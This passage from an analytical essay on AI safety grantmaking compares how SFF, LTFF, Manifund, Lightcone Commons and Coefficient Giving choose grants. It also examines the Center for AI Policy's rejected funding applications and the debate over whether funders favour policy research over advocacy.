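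On the question of research or advocacy, then, the panels differed less than the table suggests. They disagreed more about particular organisations.

### Recusal, crowding and skimming

Two of the six Main evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. In a 2021 round, evaluators declared their conflicts of interest at the start. They could answer questions about an applicant they were connected to, but they stayed out of the discussion and couldn't fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, the two Main evaluators most likely to value MIRI highly had no say over its grant.

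The other four evaluators could still fund MIRI in 2025, but they recommended only $46,000. Recusal doesn't prevent a panel from supporting a member's organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $33,000 from the Freedom panel for the Balsa Policy Institute, whose founder, Zvi Mowshowitz, was one of the panel's three evaluators. In the same list, the Main panel gave MIRI nothing, although none of its named evaluators came from MIRI. Three of that panel's six evaluators were anonymous, so one of them may have come from MIRI, but the result suggests that the low figure in 2025 wasn't only due to recusal.

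The Main evaluators may also have left funding MIRI to the Freedom panel. This can happen without any agreement between evaluators, because they take turns allocating money. If each of the two invented evaluators has $500,000, the first, acting alone, would give A $400,000 and B $100,000. But the second is also giving to B, so the first never values another dollar for B above another dollar for A. The first therefore gives A the full $500,000 and B nothing, despite thinking well of B.

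This could explain some of the zeros, but not easily a gap as large as MIRI's. Twelve applicants, including Palisade Research, METR and the AI Policy Institute, got at least $100,000 each from both the Main and Freedom panels, so the panels often both funded an applicant they liked. If the four remaining Main evaluators had been as keen on MIRI as the Freedom panel was, they would probably have contributed much more. They don't seem to have been hostile, though, because nobody publicly disowned the recommendation.

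A zero can also mean that no evaluator on a panel looked closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules require evaluators to skim every application that received one of the fund's quick early grants, but don't require a full evaluation. An evaluator with limited time and more than a hundred applications will naturally study the groups they already know or find promising.

The evaluators' original values would help distinguish between these explanations. SFF allows evaluators to publish their own inputs as long as they protect applicants' privacy and other evaluators' anonymity, so an evaluator who had rated MIRI highly but given it nothing could show this by publishing theirs.

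### How matching pledges change the scores

Applicants who take some of their money as a matching pledge choose the rate, from 25 cents to $4 of SFF money for each dollar they raise elsewhere. To collect $100,000 from SFF, an applicant must raise $400,000 at the lowest rate and $25,000 at the highest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software gives these applicants a boost, which is fair if the pledge persuades donors to give more in total. The boost is too large if the donors would have given to the applicant anyway, or if they would otherwise have given the money to something equally good.

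MIRI's pledge should have helped it with both panels, so it can't explain why the Freedom panel valued MIRI more than the Main panel did. But pledges do make it harder to compare different applicants. FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI got the two largest sums from the average evaluator, which may reflect their pledges as well as broad approval. Both had chosen the lowest matching rate, which requires the most outside money and so probably brought the largest boost.

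Twenty-nine recipients received at least some of their money in this form. For some of the largest, including MIRI, PIBBSS, Palisade, METR and FAR.AI, the pledge covered everything beyond the quick grant they had already received, so SFF was in effect offering them new money only if other donors also supported them.

### Preferences that lasted from 2024 to 2025

Comparing two rounds helps separate a panel's lasting preferences from accidents of one year. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

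| Recipient | Main 2024 | Main 2025 | Freedom 2024 | Freedom 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1,037 | 527 | 8 | 38 |
| MATS Research | 639 | 289 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 439 | 1,245 | 28 | 26 |
| Simon Institute | 344 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Topos Institute | 0 | 7 | 213 | 211 |
| Effective Institutions Project | 0 | 22 | 145 | 356 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 32 | 34 | 113 | 538 |
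| AI Futures Project | 71 | 1,530 | 352 | 361 |
| Timaeus | 343 | 80 | 0 | 195 |
| MIRI | 0 | 46 | 54 | 1,561 |

The Main panel strongly preferred the first four organisations in both years, even though all its named evaluators changed. The named evaluators in 2024 were the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025 they were Bourgon, Soares, the podcaster Nathan Labenz and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Some of the anonymous evaluators may have served in both years, but the people SFF invites to this panel seem to agree fairly widely that these groups are good.

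The Freedom panel's preferences may be those of very few people. Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Nell Watson served on it in both years and made up two-thirds of its membership. The panel gave the Topos Institute, a mathematics group, almost exactly the same sum twice, possibly only because one evaluator didn't change their mind.

Preferences can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project got over twenty times as much from the Main panel in 2025 as in 2024, after publishing its widely read scenario *AI 2027*. MIRI's grant from the Freedom panel also grew, and the panel's larger budget explains only part of the increase, because MIRI's share of the money rose from 2 per cent to 11 per cent. MIRI may have asked for far more in 2025, and it had a matching pledge, which SFF didn't offer the year before.

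The 2024 results are less reliable for the Fairness panel. Nine recipients on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list that year had no early grant, so they were not guaranteed consideration by all three panels. The nine, who included university researchers at Brown and Berkeley, received 83 per cent of the Fairness panel's money. The other panels gave them nothing, but may never have considered them. In 2025 only $5,000 of the Fairness panel's money went to such applicants, so that year's comparison is much more reliable.

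### Where the Speculators were keener

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, who make its quick early grants, are another group of judges. Seven of the fund's 2025 recipients, including the Center for AI Safety, had received more from Speculators than the panels later recommended.

The Secure AI Project had received $520,000 from Speculators, but the panels recommended $383,000. The Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns against ageing and death, had received $340,000, and the panels later recommended $220,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 from Speculators, but the panels recommended only $85,000. Much the same happened to the institute in 2024, when it received $260,000 early and the panels recommended $53,000.

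A Speculation Grant that is smaller than the final recommendation doesn't show that the Speculator was less keen than the panels. PIBBSS got only $20,000 from Speculators before the panels recommended more than $1 million. They may have wanted only to secure its place in the round, which takes the same amount from a Speculator's budget however much the panels later recommend.

Speculators also limit what the panels can disagree about. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, though an evaluator can occasionally add an application without one. A kind of work that every Speculator disliked would therefore rarely reach the panels.

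### The Freedom panel's share in 2026

The balance between the panels changed more in three years than SFF had expected. The 2026 results below are Manifund's figures from mid-October.

| Panel | 2024 expected | 2024 result | 2025 expected | 2025 result | 2026 expected | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3–10M | $11.78M | $6–12M | $14.97M | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | $1–3M | $3.29M | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
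| Fairness | $1–3M | $2.26M | $2–4M | $1.80M | $2–4M | $8.02M |

The Main panel directed slightly less money in 2026 than in 2025, although the round as a whole nearly doubled. The Freedom panel directed almost eight times the top of its expected range. The three panels directed $52.73 million in total, about $10 million less than the $63.13 million SFF recommended. The average evaluator may account for some of the difference.

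In 2024, evaluators on the Freedom panel directed an average of $1.1 million each, a little over half the Main panel's average. In 2025 they directed $4.7 million each, nearly twice the Main panel's average. If the 2026 panels were the size SFF had planned, the averages that year were about $10.4 million per Freedom evaluator and $2.2 million per Main evaluator.

Donors have a lot of control over this. They state how valuable it is to give an evaluator each additional dollar to allocate, just as evaluators do for applicants. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final grants. The Freedom panel's growth therefore suggests that donors had unusually strong trust in at least one of its members.

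Nearly half the money in 2026 comes from Dustin Moskovitz, so the panel totals now reflect how much two donors trust the evaluators, and the two may have quite different opinions of the same evaluator. The $31.22 million could reflect equal confidence from both or much stronger confidence from one.

Coefficient Giving already has professional staff to choose Moskovitz's AI grants, but by joining SFF's round he funded work that different judges had picked. Presumably he thought they would find good grants that his usual advisers would miss or couldn't make.

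### Scores and thresholds at the Long-Term Future Fund

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from −5 to +5, and an application passed if its average score was above a threshold. This meant one enthusiast had less influence than in the S-process, and one opponent had more.

Suppose four managers judge two applications and the threshold is 1.5. The first application gets +5 from one manager and 0 from the other three, so its average is 1.25 and it fails. The second gets +2 from everyone and passes. In the S-process, the manager who gave the first application +5 could have funded it without the others. If one manager changes their score for the second application to −2, its average falls to 1 and it fails too. By contrast, an SFF evaluator who gives an applicant nothing doesn't reduce what the others give.

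The fund's threshold moved with the money available, so an application could fail one month and pass a few months later without the managers changing their opinion of it. A rejection is weak evidence of what its managers believe unless you know the date and the threshold.

The Long-term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of nine applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, which gave donors a rough idea of its funding threshold. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with an industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs, and the largest was $175,000 for three years of a PhD on making AI behaviour predictable. The others included $25,000 to finish a book on international law and AI, $65,000 to test whether language models pursue goals, and $50,000 to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia.

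Four of the nine projects were technical research on AI, two concerned AI governance, two were about biosecurity, and one was field-building, so no single kind of work dominated the borderline cases. Most of the applicants had published research, advised official bodies or built up an organisation, yet their projects were close to rejection. As at grantmaking.ai, the fund seems to have had too little money for small grants to support every plausible applicant.

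The fund didn't mark which examples had passed, as a reader pointed out in the comments, so readers can't learn much more from them. A donor who thought the book was worth much more than the PhD couldn't tell whether the managers agreed. The fund published the list to raise money by showing that further donations would fund projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

### Regrantors' reasons and Lightcone Commons

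Manifund's regrantors usually decide alone and explain their grants in public comments under their own names. These comments can include things that SFF's tables leave out, such as what a regrantor hopes to learn from a project or how they know the applicant. But regrantors mainly explain the grants they made, so if ten of them looked at a project and one funded it, readers would usually see only that one's explanation.

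The judges are a deliberately mixed group. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a recruiting post for the programme, names Dmitrii Volkov, a former research lead at Palisade, and Janus, who is known for exploring AI models' minds and welfare. The programme also wants more investors, forecasters and people who work on AI rights. The role takes about five hours a month. Differences between the judges' grants will partly reflect who each of them knows.

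The post also welcomes professional grantmakers, who sometimes find grants they can't make in their day jobs. This allows a different kind of comparison, with the same judge at two institutions. If a grantmaker funds a project through Manifund after their employer has ruled it out, the obstacle was probably the employer's rules or reputation rather than the grantmaker's opinion of the work.

Lightcone Commons could produce better evidence than either system, because several donors can choose among the same evaluators. It also collects applications from Manifund, LTFF and grantmaking.ai. According to Lightcone Commons, donors can see all the applications, almost all the evaluations and records of evaluators' debates before committing money. A donor can therefore judge an evaluator's reasoning as well as their choice of grants.

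Lightcone Commons' rule for splitting costs would also leave a clearer record of agreement than the S-process does. In the earlier example with $500,000 budgets, the first evaluator liked B but gave it nothing because the second was already funding it. On Lightcone Commons, two donors who want to fund B share the cost, so both would appear among its supporters. A donor's payment would still be a poor measure of enthusiasm, because it depends on how rich the other donors are.

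The 2 per cent fee gives evaluators on Lightcone Commons a reason to please donors, because an evaluator who attracts $5 million earns $100,000. Their recommendations may shift towards what donors already believe, particularly if donors move their money each round, and this would make evaluators look more alike than they are. The fee could also reward careful work if donors track results, though good results in AI safety are hard to recognise within a year.

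The platform is partly connected to SFF. Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the software for SFF's rounds, and also applied to them and became one of the largest recipients. An earlier offshoot, Lightspeed Grants, recommended $9.62 million, which SFF included in one of its announcements at Tallinn's request. Similar results from SFF and Lightcone Commons would therefore be weaker confirmation than similar results from two unrelated groups of donors and judges.

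### Whether a fund that delegates has a theory of its own

If evaluators can ignore a donor's priorities, it is unclear whose theory of impact their grants reflect. Perhaps the donor's theory is only that certain people, arguing with each other and spending separate budgets, will find better grants than the donor could. SFF's preference for applicants with one strong supporter fits this well. That preference makes sense for a donor who expects the best projects to look bad to most judges, but much less sense for one who is mainly worried about funding something harmful.

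But Tallinn has always been able to see which grants an evaluator's budget would pay for before deciding how large to make it, because the S-process lets the donor simulate giving each evaluator more or less money. If he likes the grants, he can increase the budget, so his own beliefs about AI can affect the results without his choosing any recipient.

The more unequally a donor divides money among evaluators, the more he may be favouring those he agrees with. In the 2021 round, the evaluator with the most money directed only about twice as much as the one with the least. In 2025, the average Freedom evaluator directed nearly eight times as much as the average Fairness evaluator. A donor who just wanted a range of independent opinions would have less reason to favour one panel so heavily. But Tallinn may have been responding to the quality of the evaluators' arguments rather than to whether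 he agreed with them, and we can't tell which from the totals.

He also acts on his own beliefs more directly. He once made a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative, in addition to the grants the panels recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a separate 2024 round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", controls built into AI chips that could enforce rules on their use. By opening a round for one technology, SFF decided that these controls were worth building before any evaluator saw an application, and left the evaluators to decide who could build them best.

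## Staffing counts and the accounts of rejected advocates

Funders rarely explain a refusal in public. The fullest account comes from a rejected applicant, Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). CAIP lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI until its money ran out in 2025. That year he published seven posts arguing that AI safety funders pay for too much policy research and too little advocacy, probably because most grantmakers come from research. He counted staff to support both claims and included funders' rejection letters.

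### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe wanted to know how many people in the United States study rules for AI and how many try to get rules adopted. He searched organisations' websites, and to a lesser extent LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

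He left out people who do technical research or field-building, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone who would leave AI entirely to the companies. He also left out CAIP's ten staff, because he expected them to need other jobs soon, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI. Neither choice changes the ratio much. Adding all of CAIP's staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1, and adding only Epoch's staff, as researchers, would raise it to 4.0.

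Job titles are a bigger problem, because a think-tank fellow may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff. He tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional, which still leaves almost three researchers for every advocate. The tenth is a guess, but at the same effectiveness, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy before the two sides were equal. Outsiders can't easily check how he classified anyone, because he kept the list private. Some of the organisations on it prefer not to be known for AI safety.

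Because a headcount can't show the right ratio of researchers to advocates, he relies on an argument about supporting work. If policy research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, its value depends on how many advocates there are. With 56 advocates, one more researcher would have to make all of them about 1.8 per cent more effective to be worth as much as one more advocate. The first few researchers could surely do that, but the 203rd probably couldn't. The argument is weak where it assumes that research works only through advocates. Researchers also advise officials directly, and they sometimes discover that a popular proposal would backfire, which keeps advocates from getting a bad law passed.

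Green-Lowe also thinks the field has more policy ideas than it can use. He listed eleven that academics had proposed, often years earlier, and that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress. In a later comment, he objected to people spending five or ten times as long proposing ideas as drafting laws, though he didn't mind if they proposed five or ten times as many ideas as they drafted.

Some of his experiences in Washington support this. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, a gap that can be fixed without new research. These examples show what the first few additional advocates could do, but they are weaker evidence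 on whether the field needs hundreds.

### The backgrounds of the grantmakers

His second count covered the people who judge AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience trying to persuade others to adopt a political position. He counted people with two to four years of advocacy, or an unclear record, as half an expert, and those with about a year of internships and side projects as 15 per cent of one.

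| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

His "almost four to one" is the ratio of 19 to 5. It is much less certain than his ratio for the whole field, because reclassifying a few people would change it substantially. The ratio would be 2.2 to 1 if all five close calls were really advocates, and 8.6 to 1 if all five were researchers. The close calls included posts that Longview had advertised but not yet filled.

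His definitions also increase the count of researchers. He counted think-tank work in Washington as research, and he grouped some recent graduates with the researchers because most of their experience was at university. He left out SFF's anonymous evaluators because he had no information about them. He also didn't weight people by the money they control, although one Open Philanthropy employee could direct more in a year than all of LTFF's part-time managers together. The five funders he counted didn't include the Future of Life Institute, which runs its own advocacy arm and has funded Encode's campaigns.

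Despite these doubts, it seems safe to say that career lobbyists were rare among these grantmakers in mid-2025. It is harder to show that this caused them to favour research. Green-Lowe argues that people understand and trust work like their own, and that friendships between grantmakers and researchers make this worse. Open Philanthropy conceded in 2016 that it sometimes couldn't separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. But the preference for research could have come first, since a donor who already believed in research would naturally hire researchers to choose the grants.

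SFF is the closest thing to a test of his explanation. He rated its evaluators above average for political expertise, and it was also the most willing of the five to fund advocacy groups. That fits his explanation, but SFF's willingness could equally well be due to its money coming from Jaan Tallinn, who wants governments to restrict AI.

Grantmakers can also ask people who know Washington better than they do, and most of the five funders do so at least occasionally. He replied that many of these advisers are quite junior, such as people on their first fellowship in Congress, and that a grantmaker who ignores their advice doesn't have to record it or explain why.

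### Five refusals for one applicant

CAIP is useful for comparing funders because so many of them considered funding it. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It began in 2023 with volunteers who had no political experience and later hired lobbyists with at least a decade each. It drafted a model law that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block their release. In under two years its staff had 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

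By early 2025 it had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year. The table lists the five funders' answers, as reported by Green-Lowe, with a guess at what might have changed each one.

| Funder | Reason given | What might have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | An "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups; doubts about political skill | A stronger lobbying record |
| Longview | More promising policy groups than its donors could fund | More donors, or fewer competitors |
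| LTFF, one manager | Fear that CAIP would blur its message on extinction | Evidence that it spoke plainly |
| SFF, several evaluators | Stronger US policy groups; advice from people in Washington | Better references |
| Macroscopic | None, beyond a discussion with its advisers | Unknown |

In the most informative letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but said an ordinary charity could do that work. It found CAIP's record on lobbying, the reason to have a 501(c)(4) at all, better than it had first thought but still not good enough. Money for 501(c)(4)s was scarce, partly because donors get less favourable tax treatment.

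Open Philanthropy doubted that CAIP was good enough at politics, but the LTFF manager feared that it would become too political and be less honest about the risk of extinction to gain influence. Green-Lowe answered with three recent articles in which CAIP had discussed the danger openly, but got no direct reply. Another LTFF manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. A third said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. The fund's official answer, in March 2024, had been a standard form that gave no reasons because there were too many applications.

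So the five refusals don't show a shared objection to advocacy. Only the former CAIP employee is on record as doubting the whole approach. Longview and some of the SFF evaluators preferred other policy groups to CAIP, and SFF had funded CAIP at other times.

The five judgements may not be independent either. One SFF evaluator admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and Green-Lowe had also heard that some donors were put off by what third parties said about CAIP. If a few well-connected people in Washington had a low opinion of CAIP, that opinion could have reached several funders. It might also have been right. A commenter on Green-Lowe's funding appeal warned that donors should be wary of any group that every major funder has passed over, since funders often know things that they have good reason not to publish.

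Green-Lowe mostly blamed the early departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen. He wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had made far too much of it. Elsewhere, though, he wrote that Larsen had found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP too weak to achieve its mission in the time left. A funder could reasonably take these doubts about strategy seriously, since they came from CAIP's former chief executive.

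A former colleague of his gave a more critical account later in 2025. The colleague said that CAIP had hired too fast and put people in the wrong jobs, and that two founding members had left over disagreements about its direction. He still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, but after talking to people who knew the funders, he had come to give more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. His reading is probably the fairest. The two accounts differ mainly on how much was CAIP's fault, and both come from people who lost their jobs when the funding stopped.

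Green-Lowe has an interest in believing that the funders were wrong, and his series began as an appeal for donations, but his evidence is better than that suggests. He published the main passages of the letters, which their senders could have disputed, and he sent drafts of his last two posts to all five funders a week before publishing them. Several funders corrected factual errors. By his account, none gave him a satisfactory answer to the main complaint, though they may simply not have wanted to argue in public about an organisation they had already disappointed.

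The Center for AI Policy says it ended most of its operations in June 2025. It has laid off most of its staff. To restart, it says it would need about $150,000 a month, with at least six months of funding already secured.

### The case for written scores

Green-Lowe wants funders to publish their grant criteria and score each application against them. He did this for five years while running competitions for homelessness grants. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, three for enrolling its clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Under his proposal, grantmakers could still overrule the total score, but they would have to write down why.

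For advocacy, he suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could design and explain such a system for about $600,000 a year, or roughly half a per cent of what it then spent on AI governance.

Open Philanthropy published criteria that included an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and the cost-effectiveness of its budget. It applied them "holistically", and its letter to CAIP didn't go through them one by one. Each of LTFF's numerical scores summed up a manager's overall opinion, so applicants couldn't learn much from them.

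One grantmaker objected that groups would learn to inflate their scores, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can score the quality of meetings too, and that food inspectors publish their checklists without harming restaurants. But it is much harder to see whether a meeting changed a politician's mind than whether a floor is dirty, so scoring quality would bring back the personal judgement that he wanted to limit.

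An LTFF manager rejected the whole idea. He doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said that LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. He was wrong about other funds, since many foundations and government programmes use scoring sheets. His point about variety is stronger, because a common scoring sheet would make it harder for one enthusiastic judge to back something the others find strange, which SFF designed its process to allow. To meet this objection, Green-Lowe suggested that each grantmaker could publish their own criteria.

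Another option is to estimate how much each project changes the chance of catastrophe. Some people in the field use the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 microdooms. An LTFF manager recommended this unit to Green-Lowe, who then sent a donor a 15-page estimate of CAIP's total. The manager later decided that these estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their best guess.

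CAIP's case shows why. One major donor told him that it asked how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. CAIP's proposals were unusually ambitious and unlikely to pass, so their value depended almost entirely on how unlikely they were. A law with a 1 per cent chance of passing is worth a hundred times as much as the same law with a 0.01 per cent chance, but neither would have come close to a vote, and nobody could use a points system to tell them apart.

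The measures he suggested for advocacy are mostly things CAIP had plenty of, so they would probably have given it a respectable score without showing whether it had made any law more likely. They also wouldn't settle whether a research group deserves the money more, because that depends on how many points a funder gives for a good paper and how many for a meeting with a senator. A grantmaker who prefers research could set those weights to favor it.

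His most convincing complaint is the narrower one that nobody told him in 2023 what CAIP would have to achieve to get its next grant. He said that if he had known, he might have turned down the job or run the organisation differently. The AI researcher Neel Nanda suggested questions funders might reasonably ask, such as whether a group has offended people or is taking attention from better groups. Green-Lowe called these "great criteria", and said he would probably have accepted the verdict if a funder had told him that CAIP failed them. But he suspected that funders had only a "vibes-based metric". Agreeing on a few milestones for each grant would address much of this complaint and be far easier than producing a scoring system for the whole field.

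Informal judgement had also helped CAIP when its reputation was good. In 2024, several donors wrote it six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call.

### Too few people to judge the grants

A former Coefficient employee guessed in March 2026 that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating AI safety grants. In May, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars sat unspent for another year. He had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

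Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF evaluator, found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million, among them METR and Palisade. SFF's part-time evaluators move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. He argued that either this is fairly easy, and Coefficient could do it too, or it is hard and SFF is doing harm.

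Muehlhauser said a good group might still lack money because it wanted funders other than Coefficient, because its extra plans were worthwhile but fell below Coefficient's bar, or because it was waiting for someone to look at it. He also said the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating new organisations, by choosing a gap and recruiting a founder. That takes much longer than answering applications, which, as far as he knew, was nearly all SFF did. He was polite about SFF, but he knew of information that counted against some of its grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them.

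Others doubt that there is a shortage of grantmakers. One sceptic divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ordinary size. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The sceptic answered that this might include nearly everyone alive. Fifty grantmakers are probably enough if their main job is to review existing groups, but may not be if they are supposed to invent new ones.

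The shortage is a more innocent explanation for some of what happened to CAIP. A grantmaker with a long queue will write short letters and may never find time to explain a refusal properly. The shortage could also strengthen the claim of bias, because busy people favor work they can judge quickly and rely on the opinions of people they already trust.

Coefficient's new approach makes grantmakers' backgrounds matter more than they did in 2025. To free staff for it, Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals. An advocate with an unusual plan could at least apply to an open call, but an organisation that Coefficient creates has to start with an idea that one of its staff thinks of or likes. Muehlhauser's list of projects he wanted included some advocacy, such as promoting technology to verify agreements about AI.

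Green-Lowe wanted the large funders to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from mainstream foundations. Open Philanthropy hired one political expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for a specialist in US policy that June. More recent hiring appeals are aimed mostly at people who know AI safety well. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient's generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, who would lack the experience Green-Lowe wanted. Another option is to train grantmakers. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, describes work on a BlueDot course in the basics of AI safety grantmaking.

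### Advocacy money since the complaint

His former colleague estimated in 2025 that about 2.5 per cent of AI safety money, or about $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent, because many political grants are secret.

The complaint never fitted SFF well. Advocacy did roughly as well as policy research among its largest grants of 2025, and SFF recommended about as much for the AI Policy Institute alone as CAIP had needed for a year. SFF, at least, was judging CAIP rather than advocacy in general when it turned the group down.

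The 2026 round looks more like what he feared. PauseAI Global was the only clear campaign group among the twelve largest recipients. Those twelve got over $10 million more than the top twelve had in 2025, but most of the increase went to technical research and other work, and little or none went to policy research and advocacy. The increase therefore doesn't fit his view that funders favoured policy researchers.

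The other four funders are harder to judge. LTFF has closed, and Macroscopic and Longview publish too little to tell. At Coefficient, the limits may come from the donors as much as from the staff, and hiring former lobbyists wouldn't change the donors' preferences. One participant in the discussion *lukeprog's quick takes* said that Good Ventures seemed to have very little appetite for grants to right-of-centre organisations.

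Nobody seems to have repeated the count of researchers and advocates since 2025, although Green-Lowe says his list took him only a few hours.

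## Grants refused, blocked or withdrawn

The funders that turned down CAIP mostly doubted its skill or preferred other groups. In other disputed cases, skill was hardly an issue. A funder may object to a group's aims, such as halting all AI development, or to confrontational methods, such as blocking the entrance to a lab. It may object to something a person has done or said, even if that person's research is uncontroversial. Or it may have no objection of its own but fear that other people's anger will drive away allies, take up its time or damage its reputation. Funders seldom say which of these reasons led to their decision, so the most useful cases are those that only one reason could explain.

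### Good Ventures and the cost of defending a grant

In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported with Good Ventures' money, including research on digital minds and on the suffering of wild animals and invertebrates. It also raised its bar for other grants that were likely to draw criticism. Moskovitz said he would still fund a lot of weird things. He said capital had come to feel almost infinite, and he and his colleagues had assumed that the other resources a grant uses up were infinite too. He wanted to save more of those resources for AI safety.

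Besides money, a grant can take up a funder's attention and harm its reputation. If a $200,000 grant for insect research brings months of hostile questions, and those make it harder for the funder to get a hearing on AI policy, the funder loses much more than $200,000. A funder can think the research excellent and still want someone else to pay for it. Moskovitz explained the decision mainly in terms of these burdens on the funder, and made no particular complaint about the grantees' aims or behaviour.

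One critic replied that the odd areas had attracted other rich donors, naming Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The critic thought that work on neglected questions such as decision theory and mind uploading had helped persuade these donors that the field was worth their money, and that the field would slowly lose its appeal to others like them. This is hard to test. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialised, but no public evidence connects this to Good Ventures.

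Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He denied that it avoided everything even slightly right of centre, and said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. Open Philanthropy said smaller donors could fill the gap, and his team regularly recommended such groups to other funders. Those funders declined most of the recommendations but accepted enough that the groups often got funded. He said the real shortage was of promising right-of-centre projects.

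*SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by an evaluator in that year's SFF round, takes the same argument further. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. The evaluator complained that SFF's judges pay too little attention to this, because the software they use doesn't make it obvious and nobody trains them to care.

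A small donor who follows this advice ends up with grants that a much larger funder found too much trouble to defend. Sometimes the trouble goes away when the funder changes. Moskovitz is a prominent donor to Democrats, so a conservative think tank may be better off without his money, and some groups prefer a funder with fewer ties to AI companies. In other cases, a fund with two staff and no press office has to deal with the same trouble.

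Moskovitz has since found ways to fund some of this work indirectly. Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, but the launch post for Lightcone Commons listed Moskovitz for about $5 million in the first round and $10 million over the first year if it went well. A grant that independent evaluators picked is less of a personal endorsement. SFF's defenders have long made a similar argument, that people often treat a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund as the field's official view but don't treat SFF's stranger grants that way.

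### How SFF came to block its own recommendations

SFF has no staff of its own in the usual sense, so a company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs its rounds and arranges the resulting grants. Until 2026, people outside SFF had little reason to think that SFC judged grants. In March 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) still described its process as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes. That approach works well for grants that might achieve nothing, but is less useful for deciding on grants that might do harm.

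Applications for the main round closed on 22 April. Evaluators received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. During the round, SFC tried new eligibility rules. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the evaluators, calls the rules confusing and says that some of them aimed at "avoiding funding a large fraction of 'advocacy' projects". The rules wasted evaluators' time, left various groups unsure whether they were eligible, and risked losing good grants.

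A second evaluator endorsed the whole post in the comments and added that SFF had suggested holding off on writing about "the thing I was most concerned about" until it had a final policy in September. This may well have been the same dispute, though the evaluator didn't say so. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, replied in some detail to the complaints about lost notes, software faults and workload, but not to the one about eligibility.

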